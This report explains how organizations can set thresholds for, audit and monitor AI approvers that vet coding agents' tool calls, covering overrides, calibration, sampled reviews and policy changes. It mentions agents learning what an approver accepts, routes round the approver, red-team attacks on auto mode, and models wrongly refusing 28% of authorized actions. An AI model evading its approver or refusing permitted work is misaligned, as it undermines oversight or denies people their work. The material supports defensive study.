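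Staff at the four hospitals in the barcode study made 31,772 overrides in one month, or about 1,025 a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 17 hours a day. If nobody can review the overrides properly, staff learn that any reason they give will be accepted, and abuse becomes hard to distinguish from routine use.

Locked drug cabinets on hospital wards have the same weakness. Nurses can use an override to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order, which makes sense in an emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides when nothing was urgent. The causes included long queues and confusion about when staff could use an override. Suggested remedies included getting doctors to write prescriptions on time, which removes a reason to override,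 and allowing overrides only for particular medical needs.

A stricter approver usually creates more overrides for people to review. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day, people override 5% of wrong denials, and each review takes three minutes. At the wrong-denial rates Anthropic measured, the strict filter alone would produce about 4,250 wrong denials and 212 overrides a day, or almost 11 hours of review. The full classifier would produce about 200 wrong denials and 10 overrides, or half an hour of review. A company that wants a very strict approver therefore needs to send it fewer actions, give it better information, or pay for more reviewers.

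When many people give the same valid reason for an override, the company should change the approver's policy. For example, if developers often override denials to delete branches they created and have already merged, the policy could allow those deletions. But frequent overrides don't prove that an action is safe, because people also approve dangerous commands out of habit. A reviewer should examine a sample of the overrides before making a general exception.

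### Actions that should have no override

Zhao and Johnson advise against using escalation for a company's most sensitive information. An audit can identify who sent customer records outside the company or deleted the only copy of important data, but it can't undo either action. One person should not be able to override a denial when the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

A person also shouldn't be able to override a denial on someone else's behalf. The developer can consent to losing their own branch, but deleting a colleague's branch requires the colleague's consent. Changes to the approver's rules or the override log need similar protection, because anyone who can make those changes can remove the other safeguards.

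Anthropic designed Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, for people who may not understand shell commands. Anthropic concluded that when the typical user doesn't know enough to approve exceptions, administrators should set a boundary that allows none. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, and no part of the system could grant an exception.

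An absolute refusal can cause harm in an emergency. Suppose an agent finds that an attacker is using a production server to steal data, and shutting the server down would also destroy unsaved work. For cases like this, an organization can name a second person with authority to approve the action before it runs. This is slower than an override but doesn't leave an irreversible decision to one person under pressure. The list of actions that need a second person's approval should be short, or people will again have a reason to avoid the approver.

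Even where a hard deny in auto mode removes the override, a user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally. OpenAI blocks the first option for its own employees with settings they can't change, which require Codex to stay inside a sandbox and so rule out Full Access. The second option is available to anyone whose own account has permission to perform the action. To prevent it, the organization has to restrict that account or set the server to reject the command from everyone.

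## Setting how far the approver should lean

A stricter approver prevents some harm, but it causes more wrong denials and gives people more reason to switch it off. How strict it should be depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong denial.

### The threshold rule

Suppose an agent asks to delete branches from the team's server. Let $p$ be the probability that the deletion is dangerous or unauthorized. Let $D$ be the organization's total loss from a wrong denial, in which the approver refuses a safe action. This loss includes delay, extra computing and the developer's time. Let $M$ be the extra harm from a miss, in which a dangerous action runs.

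Approving the deletion costs $pM$ on average, and denying it costs $(1-p)D$. The approver should deny when approval has the higher average cost, which happens when

$$p > \frac{D}{D+M}$$

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a wrong denial. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, the same as with a training weight of 19.

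Suppose wrongly refusing to let the agent delete the branches costs $5 of the developer's time, and deleting the wrong branches destroys $1,000 of work. The approver should then refuse whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, so it should refuse even if it is 99% sure that the deletion is safe.

An organization can estimate the harm from wrong denials using its own logs. According to Anthropic, a wrong denial in auto mode leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. The harm is much greater if a job sits idle overnight. The average harm from a miss is harder to estimate because it includes rare disasters. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies a method from insurance to price the risk of each tool call.

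### Whether the scores are real probabilities

The rule works only if the approver's scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. Language models are often poorly calibrated. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had six open models judge whether material from seven safety benchmarks was harmful. All six were overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 13 to 37 percentage points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average gaps of 10 to 26 points for six widely used guard models. Gaps that large suggest that an approver may struggle to tell a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk.

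Those were mostly small models judging text. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, on descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. The models ranked the patients very well. In the main set of cases, the models highlighted in the paper gave a true emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. But most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

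Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested what happens when a developer trusts the scores. Several of their models were built to return probabilities. The six datasets included harmful prompts, prompt injections and recorded agent sessions, though two were about document search. If the scores were accurate, at most 5% of the inputs that a model scored below 5% would be ones it should have caught. The true share exceeded 5% in 23 of the 34 cases with a measurable result, and the average excess across all 34 was 14 percentage points.

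Some scores were wrong in the other direction and led to too many refusals. With a 15% threshold on one set of prompts, the model Jev accepted only 69% of the harmless ones. With a threshold chosen from labeled examples, it accepted 97% of them, and harmful prompts still made up less than 15% of all the prompts it accepted.

A model may also fail to act on its own estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues told six small models how serious each kind of error would be and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models did not reason step by step, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Telling the models how serious the errors were also changed their probabilities, although the evidence was the same. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026)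 similarly found that models ignored their own uncertainty even when errors carried severe penalties.

A designer can avoid both problems by asking the model only for a probability, without mentioning costs, and having ordinary software apply the threshold.

However, capable models can follow instructions that state how many times worse one error is than the other. In the emergency-care study, after the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, it caught about 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Claude models moved in the right direction, but less than their instructions called for. A stated ratio is more precise than "err on the side of blocking", but the developer still has to measure its effect.

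### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which uses labeled examples to find one number, $T$, and then converts each score $s$ into

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/T}}$$

When $T$ is above 1, every score moves toward 50%. In Hu's tests, this made the calibration error 2.8 to 6 times smaller. The shift doesn't change which of two actions looks riskier or any decision made at a 50% threshold, but it can change many decisions at a low threshold. With $T = 3$, a score of 0.1% becomes 9%, so an approver with a 5% threshold would now deny an action it used to allow.

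A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and choose the threshold whose errors do the least total harm on a set of reviewed cases. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend this for hospitals. It works even when the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model ranks cases well and new cases resemble the reviewed ones.

Conformal risk control goes further and guarantees a limit on harm. The developer labels $n$ past actions and sets a budget $\alpha$, the share of all actions that may be both harmful and approved. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the harmful actions that the approver would have allowed, $k$, and then picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

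$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 labeled actions and a budget of 1%, the approver may allow up to nine harmful ones. The guarantee covers the average rate of harm, not any single action, and holds only if future actions come from the same mix as the labeled ones.

A guarantee also helps little if its harm budget is set too high. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that operate phones. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, the harm rate was 4.4% with the paper's system and 3.6% for the agent AutoGLM with no guard. AutoGLM alone would therefore have met the 5% budget used in another of the paper's tests. The system was much better at choosing when to intervene, which the budget doesn't measure.

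This problem is worse when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, an approver that allows everything stays within a 1% limit on harmful approvals. Certifying a limit of one harmful approval per 10,000 actions takes at least 9,999 labeled actions, and that minimum is enough only if the approver allows none of the harmful ones.

Messoudi and Mansar used a related method, Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only when the labeled data provide strong evidence that it meets the limit. Across all the limits they tried, its thresholds exceeded the limit 7.8% of the time, compared with 42% when they relied on the raw scores. But at the 5% limit, it found an acceptable threshold in only 10 of 47 cases, and the system would have had to refuse everything in the other 37.

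### Anthropic's two settings compared

Anthropic published two settings without numerical thresholds, but their error rates are enough to compare them. Suppose an approver receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

| | Strict filter alone | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials among 9,990 safe requests | 849 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Misses among 10 dangerous requests | 0.66 (6.6%) | 1.7 (17%) |

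The strict filter makes about 809 more wrong denials and prevents 1.04 more misses, so it is worth using only if the average miss does more harm than about 778 wrong denials (809 ÷ 1.04). If a wrong denial costs $5, the average miss has to cost more than about $3,900.

This agrees with the threshold rule. Of the roughly 810 requests that only the strict filter denies, about one (0.13%) is dangerous. Denying them makes sense only if the threshold is below 0.13%.

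The result depends heavily on how common dangerous requests are, a figure neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published. The next table shows how many times worse than a wrong denial a miss must be before each stricter option becomes the better choice.

| Dangerous requests per 10,000 | Full classifier instead of no approver | Strict filter instead of full classifier | Denying everything instead of strict filter |
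|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 7,800 | 139,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 778 | 13,850 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 77 | 1,370 |

With 10 dangerous requests, the full classifier is the best option whenever approving a dangerous request is between 5 and 778 times as bad as wrongly denying a safe one. That range probably includes much ordinary coding work.

The two error rates come from different datasets, so no one has observed these totals in a single set of requests. The miss rates are also uncertain because they were measured on 52 actions. The strict filter's advantage of 10.4 percentage points could plausibly be from 5 to 22 points, which would put the break-even between about 370 and 1,700 wrong denials. With Anthropic's miss rates on invented data leaks (1.8% and 5.7%), the break-even would be about 2,070.

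The strict filter is also crude because it answers without reasoning. Suppose a developer instead told the reasoning stage to refuse when unsure, and this produced 2% wrong denials and 12% misses. This version would be better than the full classifier if a miss did more harm than about 320 wrong denials. Nobody has published error rates for such an approver, though it may be the most useful one to test.

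### When strictness drives requests away

An approver can't stop a request that never reaches it, and many users have chosen bypass mode to avoid interruptions. The strict filter catches 93.4% of the dangerous requests it receives and the full classifier catches 83%. If the strict setting drives a share $e$ of dangerous requests outside the approver, it stops $0.934\,(1-e)$ of them. This falls to 83% when

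$$e = 1 - \frac{0.83}{0.934} \approx 11\%$$

Beyond that point, the strict setting causes more wrong denials and also lets more dangerous actions run. Its harms outweigh its benefits even before then, because its safety advantage shrinks while most of its wrong denials remain.

| Dangerous requests driven away | Share the strict filter still stops | Wrong denials one miss must be worth |
|---|---|---|
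| 0% | 93.4% | 778 |
| 5% | 88.7% | 1,340 |
| 10% | 84.1% | 6,830 |

The table assumes that nobody avoids the full classifier, that safe and dangerous requests leave at the same rate, and that nothing else checks the requests that leave. Each assumption affects the 11% figure:

- If 5% of dangerous requests already avoid the full classifier, the strict setting can lose up to 16% before it falls behind.
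- If the sessions that leave contain twice as many dangerous requests as the others, only 6% of sessions have to leave. If they contain half as many, it takes 20%.
- If people return to manual approval instead of bypass mode, and deny about 14% of dangerous commands as Anthropic's paid testers did, the limit rises to 13%.
- With the miss rates for invented data leaks, the limit falls to 4%.

Nobody has measured how many people a strict approver drives away, but these limits are low compared with how often users have bypassed permission prompts in the past. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode when the usual alternative was answering prompts.

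### A separate threshold for each class of action

A single threshold for all actions is rarely the best choice, because the cost of a miss varies far more than the cost of a wrong denial. If a wrong denial always costs $5, the threshold is 9% for an action that could do $50 of damage on a test server and 0.0005% for one that could do $1 million of damage to customer data.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 requests affect production systems or shared data, and that 8 of the 10 dangerous requests are among them. If an organization used the strict filter for those 1,000 and the full classifier for the rest, it could expect about 120 wrong denials and 0.87 misses. This achieves 80% of the reduction in misses that using the strict filter everywhere would bring, with a tenth of the extra wrong denials. The strict filter would be worth using on the sensitive requests if a miss there were at least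 as bad as about 97 wrong denials, compared with about 3,500 for the other requests.

The calculation assumes that each setting's error rates are the same for every class of request. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode wrongly denied far more requests for high-impact targets than for low-impact ones, so the real saving could be smaller.

A single limit on overall harm can also hide failures in a rare but dangerous class. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate parts of a tool call, such as the recipient and text of an email. Targets, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of the parts. If all the violations were in targets, a 1% overall limit would allow about 8% of targets to be wrong. In one test with a 10% overall limit, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but every target that an attacker had changed got through.

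Giving each kind of part its own threshold kept violations for targets at or below 0.3%, within a 1% limit. But the agents scored only 9% to 15% on the researchers' measure of utility, compared with up to 43% under single-threshold methods. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22 labeled examples, too few for a separate guarantee, so the method grouped them with other rare, high-risk parts. An organization will have the same difficulty with its most dangerous actions because it will have few examples of them.

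### Asking a person

When the approver is unsure, it can also ask the user. Let $A$ be the cost of asking, and suppose the user always answers correctly. Asking is cheaper than approving when $A < pM$ and cheaper than denying when $A < (1-p)D$, so the approver should ask when

$$\frac{A}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{A}{D}$$

Suppose asking costs $2, a wrong denial costs $20 and a miss costs $2,000. The approver should approve below a 0.1% chance of danger, ask between 0.1% and 90%, and deny above that. If it couldn't ask, it should deny everything above about 1%.

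Asking is much less useful when the user is careless. If the user approves every safe action but also 86% of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, asking is worthwhile only when the chance that the action is dangerous is between about 0.71% and 1.03%. Asking often may make users careless, so the approver should ask only when the user has information it lacks, such as which branches they meant.

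When the stakes are high enough, the approver should refuse without asking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* for any check that sometimes gives the wrong answer. For an action with a 1% chance of danger, asking the careless user is slightly cheaper than refusing if a miss costs $2,000. If a miss costs $10,000, asking costs about $88 on average, while refusing costs $20.

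The approver can sometimes look up the missing fact instead of interrupting anyone. Wang and colleagues built a gate that checks an agent's stored information only when the result could change the decision. In one test, the gate spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs, and neither approved a harmful action.

The approver also seems to be a better judge than the agent of when to ask the user. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action that the model could take, ask permission for, ask for more information about, or refuse. The models then attempted 48 of the scenarios using simulated tools. Every model chose to ask permission more often when judging than it asked the user when acting. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. The two setups differed in several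 ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, but an approver's job is closer to judging.

Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 percentage points. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit rule for when to ask, they followed it at least 97% of the time. An organization should therefore write down which actions require asking first. Writing the rule is harder than following it, since three human annotators agreed only moderately on when an agent should act.

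The agent's question should need only a yes or no. A "yes" led the agent to act 97.5% of the time after a simple request for permission, compared with 75% when the question also asked for information.

### Prohibiting catastrophic actions

For some actions, the threshold for refusal is so low that no approver could apply it reliably. A fixed prohibition is better for these actions than a strict approver, which still approves some dangerous requests.

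Suppose one in a thousand requests to delete the only backup of a customer database is dangerous, and each wrong denial costs $50 because an administrator has to do the job by hand. At the strict filter's error rates, prohibiting these deletions is cheaper than using the filter if approving a dangerous one would cost more than about $690,000. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, the threshold is about $69,000. Losing a company's customer records could easily cost more than either amount. A prohibition also does little harm to ordinary work, since few tasks require an agent to delete a backup.

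Prohibiting individual actions doesn't stop harm that builds up in small steps, such as sending out a customer list one record at a time. *RATION* (2026) adds a limit on accumulated risk, which can stop an agent that makes more changes than its task should need.

### Testing the case for a strong lean

The best argument for a strong lean toward refusal is that some harm is irreversible, but this supports strictness only for irreversible actions. When a wrong denial costs $5 and 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous, the strict filter is worth using once the average wrong approval costs $3,900. Destroying a week of several people's work would cost more than that. Many other dangerous actions are easier to undo, though, and including them lowers the average.

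Hostile inputs also strengthen the case for leaning toward refusal, because an agent that reads web pages or email from strangers may make dangerous requests more often. At 100 dangerous requests per 10,000, the break-even falls to 77 wrong denials, or about 206 with the miss rates for data leaks. However, attacks lead to dangerous requests only if the agent falls for them, and Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks in one outside test even without an approver. Attackers can also look for dangerous actions that the approver scores as safe. Messoudi and Mansar warn that their guarantee doesn't cover such deliberate changes in the inputs, so a threshold chosen on last month's requests could fail against a new attack.

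Rare disasters that nobody has seen yet can determine whether the strict filter saves money. Suppose 99% of misses cost $100 and 1% cost $1 million. The average miss then costs about $10,100, as much as 2,020 wrong denials at $5 each, and the strict filter saves money. If only 0.1% of misses cost $1 million, the average is about $1,100, or 220 wrong denials, and it doesn't. Fifty-two examples are too few to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. An organization that can't survive the larger loss has reason to be stricter than the average cost justifies, but it would do better to prohibit the few actions that could cause that loss.

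The main argument against a strong lean toward refusing in ordinary work is that dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the strict filter is worth using only when a miss does as much harm as about 7,800 wrong denials, or $39,000 at $5 each. Few mistakes in a single developer's project would cost that much. Strictness can be even harder to justify when wrong denials cause delays. If each one stops an overnight job and costs $200, a miss has to cost about $156,000 to justify the strict filter, even when 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous.

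Some models also lean toward refusal without being told to. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested models in 30 configurations on 106 workplace decisions, many of them based on real incidents. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of the authorized actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. They did worst when an authorized action resembled a famous failure but the evidence showed it was safe. The test cases were deliberately difficult, and the evidence needed to decide was always available, unlike in the ambiguous requests where auto mode missed most unauthorized actions. Still, a developer should measure how far a model already leans before telling it to refuse more.

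The risk of lost coverage depends on who controls the settings. An individual developer can stop using a strict approver in seconds, so the 11% limit is a serious constraint. A company can block the easiest ways to avoid the approver by disabling bypass mode and restricting what employees' own accounts can do. It can then use a stricter approver for its sensitive systems.

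## Auditing the approver in use

If the approver refuses to let an agent delete old branches, nobody sees what the deletion would have done. The team can check an approved deletion later, because either work carries on or someone asks where their branch went. An organization's records can therefore show some wrong approvals but very few wrong denials, which are the more common error for a denial-biased approver.

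### What the records leave out

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) study it in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have returned for trial.

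*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system could make better decisions than its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company already knew whether the borrower had repaid. When an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Similarly, an organization can use its past approvals to test a stricter approver, but it can learn little from them about a more lenient one.

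Differences between decision-makers can show some of what would have happened if refused requests had been approved. For example, some judges release more defendants than others, so a lenient judge's cases show what happened to people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. But this gives no information about people whom every judge would jail, and an organization that uses one approver for everything has no other approver to compare it with.

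A randomized trial of two approvers can reveal more about wrong denials. Suppose an organization randomly assigns 10,000 requests to its current approver and another 10,000 to a stricter one. The current approver denies 100, and 6 of the actions it approves prove harmful. The stricter one denies 400, and 2 of the actions it approves prove harmful. Both groups should contain about the same number of harmful requests, so the stricter approver must have denied about 4 more of them. The remaining 296 or so of its 300 extra denials were wrong.

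D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The trial shows the difference between the two approvers, but not how many of the current approver's 100 denials were wrong. With harm this rare, a difference of four could also be due to chance. The method also assumes that one decision doesn't affect other requests, but an agent often responds to a denial by trying something else.

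Statistical corrections can't easily replace such a trial. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), researchers can calculate an exact answer if the recorded facts explain which cases were approved and every kind of case had some chance of approval. An organization can meet the first condition by recording everything its approver reads, but it can't meet the second if the approver always refuses a certain kind of action. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) why standard corrections often fail even when the records omit nothing relevant. Their alternative uses cases where experts consistently make the same decision.

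Expert judgment works better for auditing an approver than for auditing bail decisions. A reviewer can often tell from the conversation whether the user authorized a deletion, and from the command what it would have deleted, whereas nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Why appeals mislead

Successful appeals reveal some of an approver's wrong denials. Suppose an approver denies 1,000 requests, users appeal 100, and reviewers reverse 80 of those. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if the 900 unappealed denials were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong. The 80% reversal rate can't narrow this range, because users choose which denials to appeal. They may appeal only when they are sure they are right, and they may never notice a denial in an overnight job. Health insurers' appeal figures have the same weakness.

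A small random sample narrows the range. If reviewers examine 100 of the 900 denials that nobody appealed and find 10 wrong, the best estimate is that 90 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives 170 wrong denials, or 17% of all denials, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 24%.

### Reviewing and replaying denials

As in tests before launch, reviewers should judge a random sample without seeing the approver's verdict. If the sample contains only denials, they know the verdict anyway, so an auditor should mix in approved actions. The auditor should also sample each class of action separately. If deletions on production systems make up 2% of denials, a simple random sample of 200 denials would include only about four.

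Even a sample too small to give a precise error rate can reveal a systematic mistake. *Soei* (2026) describes a set of rules for detecting whether coding agents had checked their own work. For each version of the rules, a researcher read 30 randomly chosen episodes without knowing how the rules had classified them. The readings exposed errors that the overall rates had hidden, including one case where the rules counted copying a script to a server as running it. They also showed that the researcher had wrongly left out some brief checks because they didn't look like tests.

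An earlier model's mistake can mislead an AI reviewer. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested this by having AI auditors look for defects in work done by chains of AI agents. Some episodes had no defect, but one of the agents had raised a false alarm. A GPT-4.1 Mini auditor claimed a defect in 34.6% of a sample of these episodes, and a Claude Haiku 4.5 auditor did so in 74.7%. The Claude auditor claimed a defect in only 40.4% of the episodes that had one. These are small models, and the task didn't involve permission requests, but the results are a good reason to hide the approver's explanation from an AI reviewer too.

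The wording of the question can also mislead auditors. An earlier prompt told the auditors that a defect existed, and they accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3% of episodes with no defect and no alarm. It is therefore safer to ask "Did the user authorize this action?" than "Why was this action unauthorized?"

When reviewers can't tell what a command would have done, they can run it in a disposable copy of the system. The software has to save the files as they were when the approver denied the request, because the same command may do something different a week later.

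An organization can also run whole tasks in disposable copies, with and without the approver. Ji and colleagues did this for their 128 cleanup tasks, and the run with auto mode on cost about $16 and took just over six hours. In bypass mode, the agent finished 38 tasks without touching anything forbidden, compared with 42 in auto mode. With the approver, it gained five tasks that involved restarting services and lost one that involved deleting stored files. This comparison measures the approver's net effect on safe, completed work, which the error rates don't show directly.

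A copy can also distort the result. If the copy lacks the usual command-line tool, as agents found in this test, a denied command may fail there and look harmless when it isn't. A copy can't safely reproduce a payment or an email to a customer, and it can't show whether the user wanted the action.

### Approving a random few

An organization can learn what denied actions would have done by letting a small random sample of them run. Suppose the approver denies 600 fully reversible actions in a month, and the software approves 30 of them at random anyway. If 27 of the 30 are safe and authorized, an estimated 90% of the 600 denials were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%.

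This is acceptable only if a wrong approval does no lasting harm. A fixed rule should determine which actions qualify, because the audit is partly testing the approver's judgment of what is reversible. Deleting a developer's own branch could qualify if the software first saves a copy and the developer has agreed to the audit. Sending a file outside the company could never qualify, because the disclosure can't be undone.

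The software should make one random choice for each action and store it. If it chose again for each request, an agent that requested the same action three times would have a 14% chance of approval instead of 5%.

The result applies only to reversible actions. An approver that is wrong about 90% of those may be right about most irreversible actions, which are the main reason for leaning toward refusal. Organizations still need reviewers and replays for irreversible actions.

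### Looking for misses among approvals

Auditors can check a random sample of approvals to estimate how often dangerous actions get through. If they check 3,000 approvals and find no dangerous actions, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%, using the same formula as for a test with no misses.

At 50,000 approvals a day, that 0.1% limit still allows up to 50 dangerous actions a day. It also doesn't establish a low miss rate, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the approver handles 10,000 requests and denies 100, and reviewers find that 30 of those denials were correct. If up to 0.1% of the 9,900 approved actions were dangerous, the approver may have missed up to 10 dangerous actions while stopping 30, so its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

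The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every dangerous action they see. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI auditors on short computer programs. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight independent readings together flagged 30.0%, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. If an AI reviewer recognized only 30% of dangerous approvals, finding none in 3,000 would rule out only rates above about 0.33%. If it also wrongly flagged 16% of safe approvals, people would have about 480 false alarms to check. Finding unauthorized actions may be easier than finding bugs, so an organization should measure its own reviewers on cases with known answers.

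Reviewers also have to decide when the approver should have acted. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research asks whether an approver should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. If the approver lets an agent write a dangerous script but blocks the command that would run it, the first decision wasn't necessarily a miss.

### Planting test requests

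An organization can test its approver in live use by planting requests with known right answers, which avoids the long wait for real dangerous requests. The planted requests should include authorized ones as well as dangerous ones, and none of them should run, whatever the verdict. Anthropic used a version of this method on its paid testers by replacing the text of one permission prompt.

The planted requests should enter the system at the same point as the agent's own tool calls, so that the test also shows whether a broad rule or an exemption lets a dangerous action skip the approver. The organization should leave them out of its ordinary statistics, since even a few could noticeably raise a denial rate of around 1%.

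A planted test covers only the dangers its designer thought of. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 a researcher's attack succeeded in small trials against auto mode, which had stopped every attack in an earlier outside test. Auditors therefore need to keep adding new cases, including some from real incidents.

### Signals from everyday use

Sampling takes time, so organizations also need measurements that can reveal problems between audits. Trębacz and colleagues list the ones OpenAI tracks for Auto-review: how often agents ask to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or denies, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it often flags.

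None of these shows whether a decision was right. The denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode does real work "without slowing legitimate tasks", could be mostly correct or mostly wrong, so counting them can't support that conclusion.

An organization can use changes in these numbers to decide where to look.

| Signal | What a rise may mean | What to check |
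|---|---|---|
| Denials in one class of action | The agent is overreaching, the work has changed, or the approver has become stricter | A random sample of denials from that class |
| Overrides | The approver is too strict, or people override it from habit | The actions themselves, before the reasons people gave |
| Repeated requests | Denials are unclear, or the approver lacks a fact | Whether anything changed between attempts |
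| Sessions in bypass mode | People are avoiding the approver, or more work is happening in isolated environments | What the agent could reach, and whether a denial came first |
| Actions that change something but never reach the approver | Someone has widened the sandbox, or a new rule or tool skips the check | Which setting let the actions through |

Denials should also be logged separately from technical failures. According to OpenAI, Codex reports timeouts separately and includes a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. An organization that counted timeouts as denials could conclude that its approver was strict when the server was only slow.

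OpenAI also uses an AI agent to investigate security alerts about unusual Codex activity. The agent examines logs of the user's original request, the approval decisions and the results, then passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI uses the same logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where its settings need adjustment.

### Why a denial rate falls

A falling denial rate can mean that the agent has learned to propose fewer unauthorized actions, that the approver has become more lenient, or that risky actions no longer reach the approver. An organization can usually tell these apart by rerunning saved requests through the current approver, planting test requests, and measuring what share of state-changing actions gets reviewed.

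| Explanation | Saved requests | Planted dangerous requests | Share of changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent | Same verdicts as before | Caught as often as before | About the same |
| Weaker approver | Fewer denials | Caught less often | About the same |
| Lost coverage | Same verdicts as before | Some never reach the approver | Lower |

The saved-request test works because an approver, unlike a loan officer, can judge an old case again without remembering it. Each request should go to the approver several times, since its verdict on the same request can vary.

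A change in the mix of work can also lower the overall denial rate. Suppose an approver denies 5% of requests that affect production systems and 0.5% of all others. If production requests fall from 10% of the total to 5%, the overall rate falls from 0.95% to about 0.73%, although the agent and the approver behave as before. Reporting the denial rate for each class of request avoids mistaking this shift for a change in behavior.

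An agent that has learned what its approver tends to accept is harder to detect. Its requests would look better, the approver would judge old requests the same way as before, and planted requests would reveal nothing. Sampling recent approvals offers the best chance of noticing, because more of the approved actions would be unauthorized.

### Testing again after a change

A change to the approver model, the agent model, the sandbox, the tools or the policy calls for a new test. A new approver model can behave differently under the same policy. A new agent model proposes different actions and makes different mistakes, which can change the error rate of an unchanged approver.

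These changes come quickly. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) corrected its description of the product to match version 2.1.246 on August 26, and had to do so again for version 2.1.322 on November 12. Administrators can limit which versions will start, which gives them time to test a new one. But in many sessions the approver's check runs on Anthropic's servers, so keeping a developer's computer on one version may not keep the approver the same.

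Before switching approvers, an organization can run the new one alongside the old one. Both judge every request, but only the old one's decisions take effect. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 20,000 requests. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so reviewers need to examine only the 200 to learn which makes fewer errors. Reviewers can look up the outcome of any action that only the old approver allowed, but they have to judge or replay any action that only the new one would have allowed.

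Looking at individual cases also shows where an improvement has made the approver worse. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo Research tested it on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of attacks, then out of every 1,000, the new version would catch about 60 that the old one missed and miss about 18 that the old one caught.

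Apollo Research expects to repeat such tests whenever a new version of an approver ships or the risk from AI agents rises. Results from a single test go out of date quickly. When Anthropic published its August comparison of the two products, it acknowledged that a version of Auto-review released a week earlier could change the results.

Neither company has published a blind review of a random sample of its approver's live denials. The closest published check is Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions, which came only from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. Outside tests of both products have used invented tasks or attacks, so they can't measure how often the approvers wrongly refuse ordinary users.

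### Who may change the policy

A person who can edit the approver's policy can make it more lenient without overriding any denials. In Codex, an organization can replace the part of the policy that describes its environment, and individual users can write a local policy. According to OpenAI, the organization's version takes precedence, but if administrators haven't set one, developers can write rules for the reviewer that checks their own agents.

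Separation of duties should apply here too. A developer can propose an exception, but someone else should approve it after running the saved requests under the old and new policies. The agent should not be able to edit the policy. Some teams may need different rules. Vorwerck reports that at Garner Health, teams working on the company's core intellectual property adjusted auto mode to be more or less permissive.

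A change that seems to make a system safer should still be checked for side effects. Claude Code can run an organization's own scripts, called hooks, at set points in a session, and one administrator setting turns hooks off. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* points out that this also stops the organization's own hooks, so an organization that uses them to record what agents do could lose those records.

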